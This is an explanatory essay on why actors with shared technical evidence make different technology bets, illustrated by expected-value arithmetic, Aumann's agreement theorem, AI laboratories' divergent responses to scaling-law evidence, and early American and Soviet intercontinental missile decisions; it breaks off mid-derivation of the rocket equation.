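# Why states and firms with the same technical facts make different bets on frontier technology

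## What a technology bet is, and how the same facts can support different ones

At the end of the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both took German V-2 rockets and some of the engineers who built them. In the years that followed, Soviet planners gave priority to long-range rockets, while American planners put most of their money for long-range attack into bombers. Both countries had people who understood the same rocket physics.

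Each government was making a technology bet, which is a large commitment of money and people to a technical route before anyone knows whether it will work or be profitable. Companies make such bets too, for instance on new drugs or chip designs. Some bets are brute-force projects, which seek a result mainly by spending more on a known method rather than waiting for a more elegant one. Their outcome is uncertain because nobody has run the method at the planned scale. The best-known current example is training ever larger AI models with more computing power. AI laboratories that read the same published results still disagree about how far this approach can go.

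Comparing two such decisions relies on shared facts, meaning the published or widely known technical evidence available to all the actors compared. If two actors had the same facts and chose differently, something besides the facts must explain the difference. That inference fails if one of them knew something the other did not.

### How far the facts are really shared

Secrecy is an obvious reason why governments may not have the same technical facts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb until the late 1970s, when the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced it together and printed it. A government considering a hydrogen bomb project before then had different evidence from one considering it afterwards, even if their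 physicists had read the same journals.

A more recent gap appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), mentions that the evaluators also worked from a private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. A competitor therefore has METR's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. Full access would not have settled everything, since much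 of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it.

Practical skill is harder to share than documents. Engineers can publish the design of an engine and still leave out the small adjustments that made it run, perhaps because nobody wrote them down. A team that knows how to make those adjustments can reasonably expect a better chance of success than a team that has only read the design. Its confidence may therefore be accurate, even if it looks like optimism to outsiders.

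States and firms can share the same facts to a greater or lesser degree, so when comparing their bets it is useful to ask whether the difference in what they knew was large enough to explain the difference in what they did.

### A simple rule for deciding

Suppose an actor commits to a project only if

p × V − C > 0

where p is the chance that the project succeeds, V is the payoff (what success would be worth to this particular actor, given its aims and position) and C is the cost. Let p be 0.2 and C be 10. For an actor to whom success is worth 100, the expected result is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = +10, and it commits. For an actor to whom success is worth 30, the result is 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4, and it declines. They agree about the science, the odds and the price, and they still part ways.

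Dividing the cost C by the chance of success p gives the break-even payoff, which is 50 here. Dividing C by the payoff V gives the break-even chance of success, which is 10% for the first actor and about 33% for the second. An actor with a lot to gain can therefore back a project that it expects to fail nearly nine times in ten, without being unusually optimistic about the technology.

A difference in beliefs has the same effect. If a technology costs 10 to build and both actors value success at 100, but one puts the chance of success at 0.2 and the other at 0.05, they expect net gains of +10 and −5. An outsider who sees only that one built it and the other did not cannot tell whether they differed in their beliefs or in how much they valued success. Heavy spending is therefore weak evidence that an actor thinks the odds are good, though it is often taken as proof.

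### Why rivals who know of each other's views do not converge

Differing values of p are more puzzling than differences in how much actors value success, since the chance that a rocket will fly would seem to be the same for everyone. The mathematician and game theorist Robert Aumann proved the classic result on such differences in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). A prior is the probability an actor gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Aumann showed that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

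Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The proof starts from the set of all situations compatible with what the two people commonly know. The first person's information divides this set into parts she can tell apart. Her posterior for the event is the same number in every part, so her probability for the event across the whole set is also that number. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Because they share a prior, both numbers are the probability of the same event across the same set, so they must be equal.

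Aumann illustrates this with two people and a coin of unknown bias. Both start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But suppose each had tossed the coin four times, one getting three heads and the other three tails, and neither knew how many tosses the other had made. Their figures would again be 2/3 and 1/3, but neither could tell whether the other's figure came from one toss or four. One exchange may not be enough for them to agree, so they have to keep announcing revised figures until they do.

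Competing laboratories are stuck at that point. Each sees the other's announcements but doesn't know how many unpublished experiments lie behind them, or whether the announcements are sincere. In Aumann's account, two people's posteriors become common knowledge if they tell each other their figures and trust each other, but rivals have good reasons to do neither. A company raising money gains from sounding confident, while a government hiding a weapons programme gains from sounding doubtful.

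*The Common Priors Assumption*, by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay (2005), shows how a new shared fact can widen the disagreement between two countries, even when both start from identical priors and reason correctly. In its example, the countries watch a new weapon in somebody else's war. There are six equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 6, and country A would beat country B only in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. Both countries have seen how the weapon performed, but they rule out different states because they have different military histories and advisers. A has narrowed the possibilities to states 2 and 6, so it gives itself a 1/2 chance of winning. B has narrowed them to 2, 5 and 6, so it gives A a 1/3 chance. Both then learn that the true state is not 6. A becomes certain that it would win, while B raises its estimate of A's chances only to 1/2, so the gap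 between their estimates grows from 1/6 to 1/2.

This example is constructed, and Fey and Ramsay note that enough further learning would bring the two countries' estimates together. It is still a reason not to assume that a new public result, such as a successful test, will bring rivals' estimates closer.

### The dispute over common priors

Economists have disagreed for decades about Aumann's other condition, that both parties start from the same prior. The case for it goes back to John Harsanyi, whose view Aumann reports. Harsanyi held that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities, so any difference must come from a difference in information. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists believed this. The standard theory of choice derives both utilities (how much an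 actor values outcomes) and probabilities separately for each decision-maker. Yet economists readily let utilities, the V in the rule above, vary from person to person, while they resist letting probabilities, the p, do the same.

Morris's main argument against common priors is that, by Aumann's theorem, people who shared priors could never disagree in public, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Aumann anticipated this argument and replied that people may respect each other's judgement and still suspect each other of systematic bias. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014) weakens the argument in another way. Aumann's proof also assumes, for example, that the parties have common knowledge of which prior they share and of the fact that each revises it by the rules of probability. Lederman shows that if such assumptions are relaxed, two people can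 share a prior, have common knowledge of each other's posteriors, and still disagree, so persistent disagreement does not prove that people have different priors.

The question may also not always make sense. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objects that the prior stage has no meaning if these models are read as simply describing what people now believe about the world and about one another. The objection applies with some force to organisations, because no two air forces or companies ever existed without any experience and held a pure prior.

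Fey and Ramsay defend common priors on different grounds, as a way to keep explanations disciplined. They argue that saying two states fought because their priors differed is like saying that "nations fight wars because they like to". If the difference came from education, culture or experience, it is a difference in information, and a theorist should describe it as one. If it came from none of these, it is hard to say what it is. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) goes further, using the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they attribute the disagreement to their priors and still consider themselves rational, each must believe that the process that formed his own prior tracked the size of the universe and that the process that formed his colleague's did not. Ordinary explanations of temperament, such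 as genes or upbringing, give neither of them any reason to believe this. By the same reasoning, a firm that is confident because its founders were confident people has no good reason to trust its view over a more pessimistic competitor's.

Hanson's argument concerns what it is reasonable to believe, which may differ from what people actually believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who had agreed to examine their differences together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Scientists who design joint tests with their opponents also seldom give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of responses reported a change of belief, 24% reported none,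 and about 41% were "complicated". *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, sorts the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. It traces the split over existential risk mainly to the causal premises, which are about how things work. Podcast guests may differ from the people who set budgets, but the finding fits Fey and Ramsay's picture of countries that see one event through different theories.

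Morris seems right that some differences in belief persist after discussion. Fey and Ramsay are right that "they had different priors" explains a decision only once somebody has shown where the priors came from, whether training, past projects or the choice of whom to hire.

### Where the divergence can enter

Some actors make different bets only because their estimates contain random errors. Bostrom and colleagues model a group of actors who all want the same thing and each make an honest but noisy estimate of a project's value. If the true value is −1 and the typical error is 1, a lone actor goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. With four independent actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. The one who does is the one with the highest estimate, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overvalued the goods most. Historians may later look for a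 special trait that explains that actor's choice when there was none.

Other differences are systematic, and most appear in the case of the actor for whom V is 30, who declines the bet at −4.

- Beliefs change p. If this actor thinks the chance of success is 0.4, it expects +2 and commits.
- Payoffs change V, and anything that lifts V above 50 reverses the decision. In an armed force, doctrine (its settled view of how it will fight and which weapons it needs for that) does much to fix this number.
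- Whoever approves the money may not be the one who bears the cost. Under a soft budget constraint, where a project that overspends can expect to be given more, a manager may count on paying only half of C. The manager's own sum is then 6 − 5 = +1, though the organisation as a whole still expects to lose 4. A committee can also block a worthwhile project because it would drain its members' own budgets.
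- People judge early cost differently. The first version of a machine is usually expensive, and unit costs often fall along a learning curve as the total number made grows. Someone who expects C to drop from 10 to 5 arrives at +1, while someone who goes by the price of the first version stays at −4.
- Rivals change the value of doing nothing. If standing still would cost this actor 5, because a competitor would get there alone, then an expected loss of 4 is the better choice.
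- The ability to survive a loss matters even when the sum is favourable. The actor with V = 100 expects +10, but has an 80% chance of losing its stake of 10. If it owns only 10, it can try once. If it owns 100 it can try ten times, and provided the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of at least one success.
- Resources already in hand lower C. An actor that has the factories or the trained staff from earlier work may need to spend only 4 more, which brings the result to +2.

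Several of these lead to the same visible decision. The manager who expects a bailout and the engineer who expects costs to fall both arrive at +1 and sign. Telling them apart requires either internal evidence, such as forecasts or the minutes of a budget meeting, or a moment when only one item changed.

Bostrom and colleagues describe how, in 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that the fission of uranium released more neutrons than it took to trigger it, which meant that an enormously powerful explosion was possible. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, and he resolved to tell nobody. After the war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started the British atomic bomb project. He had reversed his decision on the same physics because his view of what a rival would do with it had changed.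 He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

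## How AI labs read the same evidence on scaling

Most of the early evidence for large language models was public. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at Google and at OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, published results suggesting that bigger models worked better. In 2020 OpenAI trained a model ten times larger than any earlier one of its kind. Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California, had the money and computers to do the same but held off.

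The obvious explanation is that the labs disagreed about the scaling hypothesis, which holds that simple neural networks become generally capable if they get enough data and compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models). A neural network is a program that computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. Believers thought scaling up such networks could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across almost all intellectual work.

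### What everyone could read by early 2020

The models of that period are long obsolete, but they were the evidence on which laboratories had to decide.

The transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models since, came from Google. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a better way to translate, and it beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than 2 points on a standard translation score. It also let chips do more of the work in parallel, which turned out to matter more because a laboratory with many chips could use them all on one model.

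GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. It wrote surprisingly fluent text, but a sceptic could point to many weaknesses. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-2 scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, without extra training for the task. It scored 55 on CoQA, a test of conversation about a passage of text, and by 2020 the best specialised system scored more than 35 points higher.

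### What the scaling law predicts

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) gave believers in scaling their best argument. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the loss of each. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/10 has a loss of about 2.3. Raising that probability to 1/5 lowers the loss to about 1.6.

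When data and training time were not holding a model back, its loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the measurements. Similar laws held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

These exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly with scale. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which lowers it by about 5%. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much.

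The regularity of the pattern impressed believers in scaling. Some trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's design hardly mattered either. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. If the pattern continued, a laboratory could get better predictions by spending more money, without waiting for a new idea, which makes scaling a brute-force project.

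The scaling law does not predict what a model with a lower loss will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether better prediction would carry over to useful tasks, and they suggested that a smooth curve might hide sudden changes in ability. They also had no theory of why the law held, so they could not easily tell where to trust it. Why the law holds is still unclear, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

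The curve also had to flatten somewhere, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that two of their laws would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), so at least one law had to fail by then. They warned that this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, according to Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). A careful reader in early 2020 could therefore expect the curve to flatten almost immediately or much later.

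### GPT-3 and the Chinchilla correction

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 40 for GPT-2, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Brown and colleagues tested whether it could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. It scored 85 on CoQA, thirty points above GPT-2. On TriviaQA, a quiz, it got 64% with no examples and 71% with several, which matched or beat every system that answered without looking things up. The team trained eight models of different sizes, and the larger ones tended to benefit more from examples.

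The same paper also gave doubters evidence. GPT-3 still did poorly on some reading tests and at judging whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues also flagged a few scores that might be too high because the training text included test questions. Branwen later recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many researchers found the paper disappointing, since a model more than 100 times larger had brought only moderate gains on standard tests. They focused on the largest model's results, while believers focused on how performance improved with size. Even Branwen, who sided firmly with the believers, admitted to having expected the curves to bend before 100 billion parameters.

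Two years later DeepMind researchers showed that part of the shared evidence was wrong. Under the recipe of Kaplan and colleagues, a laboratory with ten times more compute should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted the loss with the formula

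L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and the other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data. The fitted values of α and β are close to each other, so it pays to shrink both penalties together.

To check this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as the company's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

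The earlier mistake came partly from the training schedule. During training, the size of each adjustment to the parameters shrinks on a schedule, and a model does best when the schedule ends as the data run out. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and measured losses along the way. A model partway through a long schedule performs worse than one that has finished a short schedule on the same amount of data, so they underestimated what a model could learn from less data. This contributed to their conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

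Other groups have since confirmed that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), although the best ratio depends on data quality. The usual rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often go far past 20 on purpose because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

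OpenAI had therefore made its bet with a training method that wasted a good deal of compute, and the bet succeeded anyway. The correction changed how a lab should divide its compute but was not a reason to spend less on it.

### How one result can push two laboratories apart

Suppose two laboratories are asking whether scaling will work. One starts with a prior of 5% and the other with 50%. GPT-3 comes out, and both agree that results this good are four times likelier if scaling works than if it doesn't. Bayes's rule tells each of them to multiply its odds by four:

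posterior odds = prior odds × 4

The sceptic's odds go from 5:95 to 20:95, or about 17%. The believer's go from 50:50 to 200:50, or 80%. A project that costs 3 and would be worth 10 if it succeeded breaks even at a 30% chance of success. If each spends heavily only above that threshold, only the believer builds.

These numbers are invented to illustrate how much a prior can affect a decision. Both laboratories became more confident and neither made a mistake, yet the gap between them grew from 45 percentage points to 63. With evidence of this strength, any laboratory that started below about 10% would stay under the threshold. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise the sceptic's estimate to 46%, and it would start building too, so its low prior would look like a delay to outsiders.

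The two might also disagree about the factor of four. Someone who expects a text predictor's test scores to keep rising even if the method could never lead to general intelligence will learn little from higher scores. If the factor is 1.5, the sceptic moves only from 5% to 7%. This kind of disagreement lasts longer because many more results of the same type would barely reduce it.

### Why OpenAI committed and Google's laboratories did not

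Branwen's essay is the best-known account of the split from the time. Branwen wrote that OpenAI's leading researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, held the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, which is that complex abilities will emerge without anyone designing them when a simple, scalable design is made bigger. In Branwen's account, DeepMind held a weaker form, expecting to have to find the right algorithms one at a time, with the brain as a guide, before scaling each one up, while Google Brain was too practical for either view and mostly scaled systems it could use in products such as Google Translate.

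Branwen was an outsider, working from published research and Twitter posts. The essay's main evidence was that 152 days after GPT-3's release, no other laboratory had announced a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters. This evidence isn't very strong, because a large model takes months to plan and train, and laboratories don't have to announce their work. DeepMind described Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, in 2021, so it probably changed course sooner than the essay suggested it would.

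Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind, has since given his own reasons to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby for the biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which UX Magazine excerpted. One was the grounding problem. A machine can read that a dog has legs, but it can't connect the word to a real dog's legs without some contact with the world. Hassabis used to ask himself how much anyone would understand about weight, or about a glass hitting the floor, after reading all of Wikipedia. He now thinks he misjudged this, partly because people who have experienced the world rate the models' answers and so pass on some of their grounding.

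His other doubt was about the variety of human behaviour, which he would once have guessed took something like 10^50 bits to describe. The internet has roughly 14 trillion words, a little over 10^13, so on that guess a model could read all of it and still have seen almost none of that variety. He now thinks that about 10^13 is enough to capture most of what people do. The figures are loose, but the reasoning explains why GPT-3's curves might not have persuaded him. A falling loss shows that a model is getting better at predicting text, but not whether text contains enough to make a machine intelligent, which is what he doubted.

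Hassabis gave these reasons after OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had become a sensation, when he had an incentive to make his oversight sound principled. But he held at least part of this view about a decade before GPT-3. DeepMind's original business plan, from around 2010, listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among hypotheses it described as mistaken.

The origin of this view is also fairly clear, which answers Fey and Ramsay's complaint about unexplained priors. DeepMind had succeeded with systems that learned by acting, first in Atari games and then in Go. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said the company's special skill from 2012 on was combining neural networks with reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from feedback. People who had succeeded this way for years had some reason to expect the same approach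 to produce the next success.

### Other explanations for Google's caution

Mallaby's book also points to research culture. Sutskever liked that OpenAI revered engineers, whereas academics, in Mallaby's telling, tend to look down on engineering. Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as all brute force and no intelligence. But DeepMind was willing to use large amounts of compute once it believed it had the right algorithm. Branwen cites an estimate that GPT-3 needed only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind built in 2017. DeepMind's contempt therefore seems to have mostly reflected its belief that the right algorithm had to come first.

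Disbelief in scaling doesn't fully explain Google Brain's choices either. In 2019 Google researchers trained a language model with 11 billion parameters, seven times the size of GPT-2. They were willing to scale up, but not to train a much larger model next.

Reputational risk is a popular explanation for Google's caution, but it fits 2022 better than earlier years. A company with billions of users has more to lose than a start-up when a chatbot says something offensive. That can explain why a company keeps a model to itself, but not why it declines to train one, and by 2022 Google had already trained LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written that year, Branwen predicted that fear of bad publicity would stop the largest companies from giving the public direct access to their best models. Branwen later called this the essay's most important wrong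 prediction, because ChatGPT's success in late 2022 frightened those companies into abandoning their caution.

Google's secure income matters more than it first appears to, because low confidence alone can't explain why DeepMind didn't train its own GPT-3 as a cheap precaution. Branwen estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, and Mallaby says that Google was putting nearly a billion dollars a year into DeepMind. At $5 million, even the sceptic in the example above should have gone ahead. If success were worth just $100 million, the training run would break even at a 5% chance of success, and the sceptic put the chance at 17%.

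Budget figures omit both the time of a few very good engineers and what Google would have gained by going first. A rich company that already has the chips and the staff can let someone else run the experiment and copy it if it works. Google more or less did this, though the wait was embarrassing. After ChatGPT's release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind and Google Brain, and by Mallaby's reckoning the combined laboratory overtook OpenAI within two and a half years.

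OpenAI was at a disadvantage against corporate laboratories, which, as Fortune (2019) reported, often belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses and didn't pay market rates for computers. Elon Musk, its biggest early donor, cut back his support in 2018, and in March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. Branwen argues that OpenAI would never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose by betting on a different one.

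That explains why OpenAI was willing to take risks, but not why it bet on language. In 2017 its most expensive project was a system to play the video game *Dota 2*, which was very close to DeepMind's work. OpenAI's researchers seem to have believed in scale first and learned later that text was the best place to apply it. Different beliefs therefore explain reasonably well the direction each laboratory took, while Google's comfortable position explains why it didn't hedge.

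### Microsoft changes its mind

Microsoft is a useful comparison because its executives recorded their views before and after they changed their minds. Many of these documents became public through Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission and named Microsoft as a co-defendant.

In August 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Microsoft for computing worth about $300 million at list prices, mainly for the *Dota 2* work. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited the laboratory and seen no immediate breakthrough. The strongest argument for agreeing was the fear that OpenAI would move to Amazon. According to GeekWire, the cloud executive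 Jason Zander called the price a non-starter, and Microsoft declined. OpenAI took the project to Google's cloud instead.

On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent Nadella and Bill Gates a very different assessment. The email, Nadella and Scott (2019), *Thoughts on OpenAI*, became public in an earlier antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over games. He began to take them seriously when they used the same computing systems for language. When he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models, he became "very, very worried".

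Scott's main example was BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018. Microsoft's engineers had the design, but they needed about six months to train the large version, which had only 340 million parameters, because their computing systems were inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months when they started. Scott could also see the results in Google Search, where one measure of how well it answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points because of models like BERT.

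That month Scott and the finance chief, Amy Hood, asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. GeekWire reported the contents of their memo, an exhibit in the May 2026 trial. They wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" what Google had done, and that building its own programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". Scott also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of computers to build. The board agreed, and the companies announced the deal in July. Confino (2024) describes the email as the start of Microsoft's AI investment.

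Microsoft was, to some extent, coming round to the scaling hypothesis. Nadella testified that he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and language models was more promising than the alternatives. But he said so years later, as the head of a company that was being sued. The arguments in the documents from 2019 are mostly about Google's lead and how slowly Microsoft would catch up alone. Microsoft had learned from six months of trouble with BERT how far its own engineers were from being able to use it, which it could not have learned from the published paper. This private evidence was more about how hard it would be to go alone than about whether scaling would work.

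Microsoft also stood to gain even if AGI never arrived. Hood observed that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud computing than from a capped share of its profits. But not everyone at Microsoft agreed on the strategy. Gates had access to the same information and wanted the company to build its own AI.

Microsoft made its deal with OpenAI before the scaling-law paper and GPT-3 came out. Within six months the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Microsoft had therefore paid for some of the evidence that other companies later used to decide whether to bet on scaling.

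### The researchers who still bet on other routes

Sutskever, who had done as much as anyone to start the scaling race, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an age of research. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He argued that models generalise far worse than people do. They excel on tests but make mistakes in ordinary work, such as fixing one bug, introducing another, and then bringing back the first. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while but to stall before they could learn as people do.

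Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, left at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is building systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensor data. His main objection to language models resembles the grounding problem that once worried Hassabis. Hassabis dropped that concern after seeing what the models could do, but LeCun still holds it. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By 2023, language models were answering questions like that correctly.

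LeCun also has a mathematical argument. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each token, and nothing later repairs the error, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)^n

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is entirely correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that errors are never corrected. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning and correct many of their own mistakes along the way, and other programs can check the result.

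Models have improved so much since these predictions that, by December 2026, the best often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Because a single false step can ruin a long proof, results like these would be nearly impossible if errors accumulated as LeCun's formula suggests.

Sutskever's complaint about generalisation has also become less convincing. The leading models now do well on unfamiliar puzzles that test whether a system can work out new rules for itself, whereas they still failed such puzzles early in 2026. But his point about ordinary work still has some merit, because even the best models often write software changes that the maintainers would reject.

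None of this proves the scaling hypothesis as people argued about it in 2020. Laboratories used enormously more compute, but they also trained models by reinforcement learning, gave them tools and set many copies to work together. Nobody knows how far larger text predictors would have got without those additions, so Sutskever can fairly say that research contributed a good share of the progress. People who declined to bet on language models at all have a weaker case.

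Models have improved most at tasks a computer can check, such as writing proofs and programs. LeCun's objection is hardest to test on these tasks because it concerns skills with physical objects. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that something else would replace the current kind of language model at the centre of AI systems within three to five years. Nearly two years later, the strongest systems are still built around language models.

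## Military doctrine and the first intercontinental missiles

AI laboratories made different bets on scaling partly because they held different beliefs about it. Histories of the first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that carry a warhead to another continent, have usually explained the different bets by doctrine, a military's settled view of how it will fight. In these accounts, the American air force knew enough in 1945 to start building an ICBM, but doctrine held it back because the pilots who ran it expected to win the next war with bombers. The Soviet army saw rockets as a form of artillery and had no such objection, so it built one first.

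In *Developing the ICBM* (1976), the best-known account of the American side, Edmund Beard argued that the United States could have had an ICBM "considerably earlier" if the air force had not neglected the idea. Gainor (2011) disagreed in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, drawing on military records and newer work on the Soviet programme. He argued that before 1954, atomic bombs were too weak and heavy, and rockets too inaccurate, for an ICBM to be worth building.

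In Beard's account, two countries with the same rocket science chose differently because different kinds of officer were in charge. If Gainor is right, they chose at nearly the same time and for nearly the same reason, and the contrast between them is mostly a myth that grew up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

### From the V-2 to an intercontinental range

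The German V-2 carried a one-tonne warhead about 320 kilometres. It was a ballistic missile, so its engine burned for only about a minute and it then coasted to its target like a shell. Nobody could stop one in flight. A missile fired from the United States at the Soviet Union had to fly about 8,000 kilometres, 25 times as far as the V-2.

The United States and the Soviet Union left Germany with much the same knowledge. The Americans got Wernher von Braun and most of the leading rocket engineers, and they took the rockets and plans from the main V-2 factory before handing it over to the Soviets. The Soviets still found enough parts and people to fly their own V-2s in October 1947. A year earlier, they had put more than 2,500 German experts on trains to Russia, about 300 of them missile specialists.

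Neither side knew how to make a warhead survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere at many times the speed of sound. Aiming was just as hard, because engineers could steer a ballistic missile only while its engine was burning, and a tiny error at that point grew over thousands of kilometres. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005), a warhead fired 5,000 miles with 1940s accuracy might have landed 75 miles from its target.

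### The air force keeps Snark and Navaho and drops MX-774

In 1946 the US Army Air Forces was paying for 28 missile projects. One of them, MX-774, was a $1.4 million contract with the aircraft maker Convair to study long-range missiles. Convair's engineer Karel Bossart set out to make the V-2 lighter. He used the rocket's outer skin as the wall of its fuel tanks and steered by swivelling the engine. He also made the warhead separate, so that the rest of the rocket didn't need protection from heat. According to Air Force Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009), the initial order was for ten test rockets, and the last stage of the plan was an intercontinental ballistic missile.

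Two rival projects had wings. Northrop's Snark was a pilotless jet. North American Aviation's Navaho began as a winged rocket with a range of 500 miles and became a missile meant to fly 5,500 nautical miles. A rocket would bring it up to speed, and then ramjets, simple jet engines that work only at high speed, would take over.

In December 1946 the government's budget office cut the air force's missile budget for the year from $29 million to $13 million. By March the air force had dropped 11 of the 28 projects. In May Major General Benjamin Chidlaw ordered more cuts, writing that Convair's MX-774 missile would bring no tangible results for eight to ten years. The air force cancelled the project on 1 July 1947, and Convair used the leftover money to launch three test rockets in 1948. All three fell well short of their planned altitude.

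Chidlaw's staff gave two technical reasons for the decision. One was the unsolved problem of heat, and the other was that MX-774 burned alcohol, which they thought too weak a fuel. The second complaint is easy to check. To reach a speed v, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed u needs

full weight / empty weight = e^(v/u)

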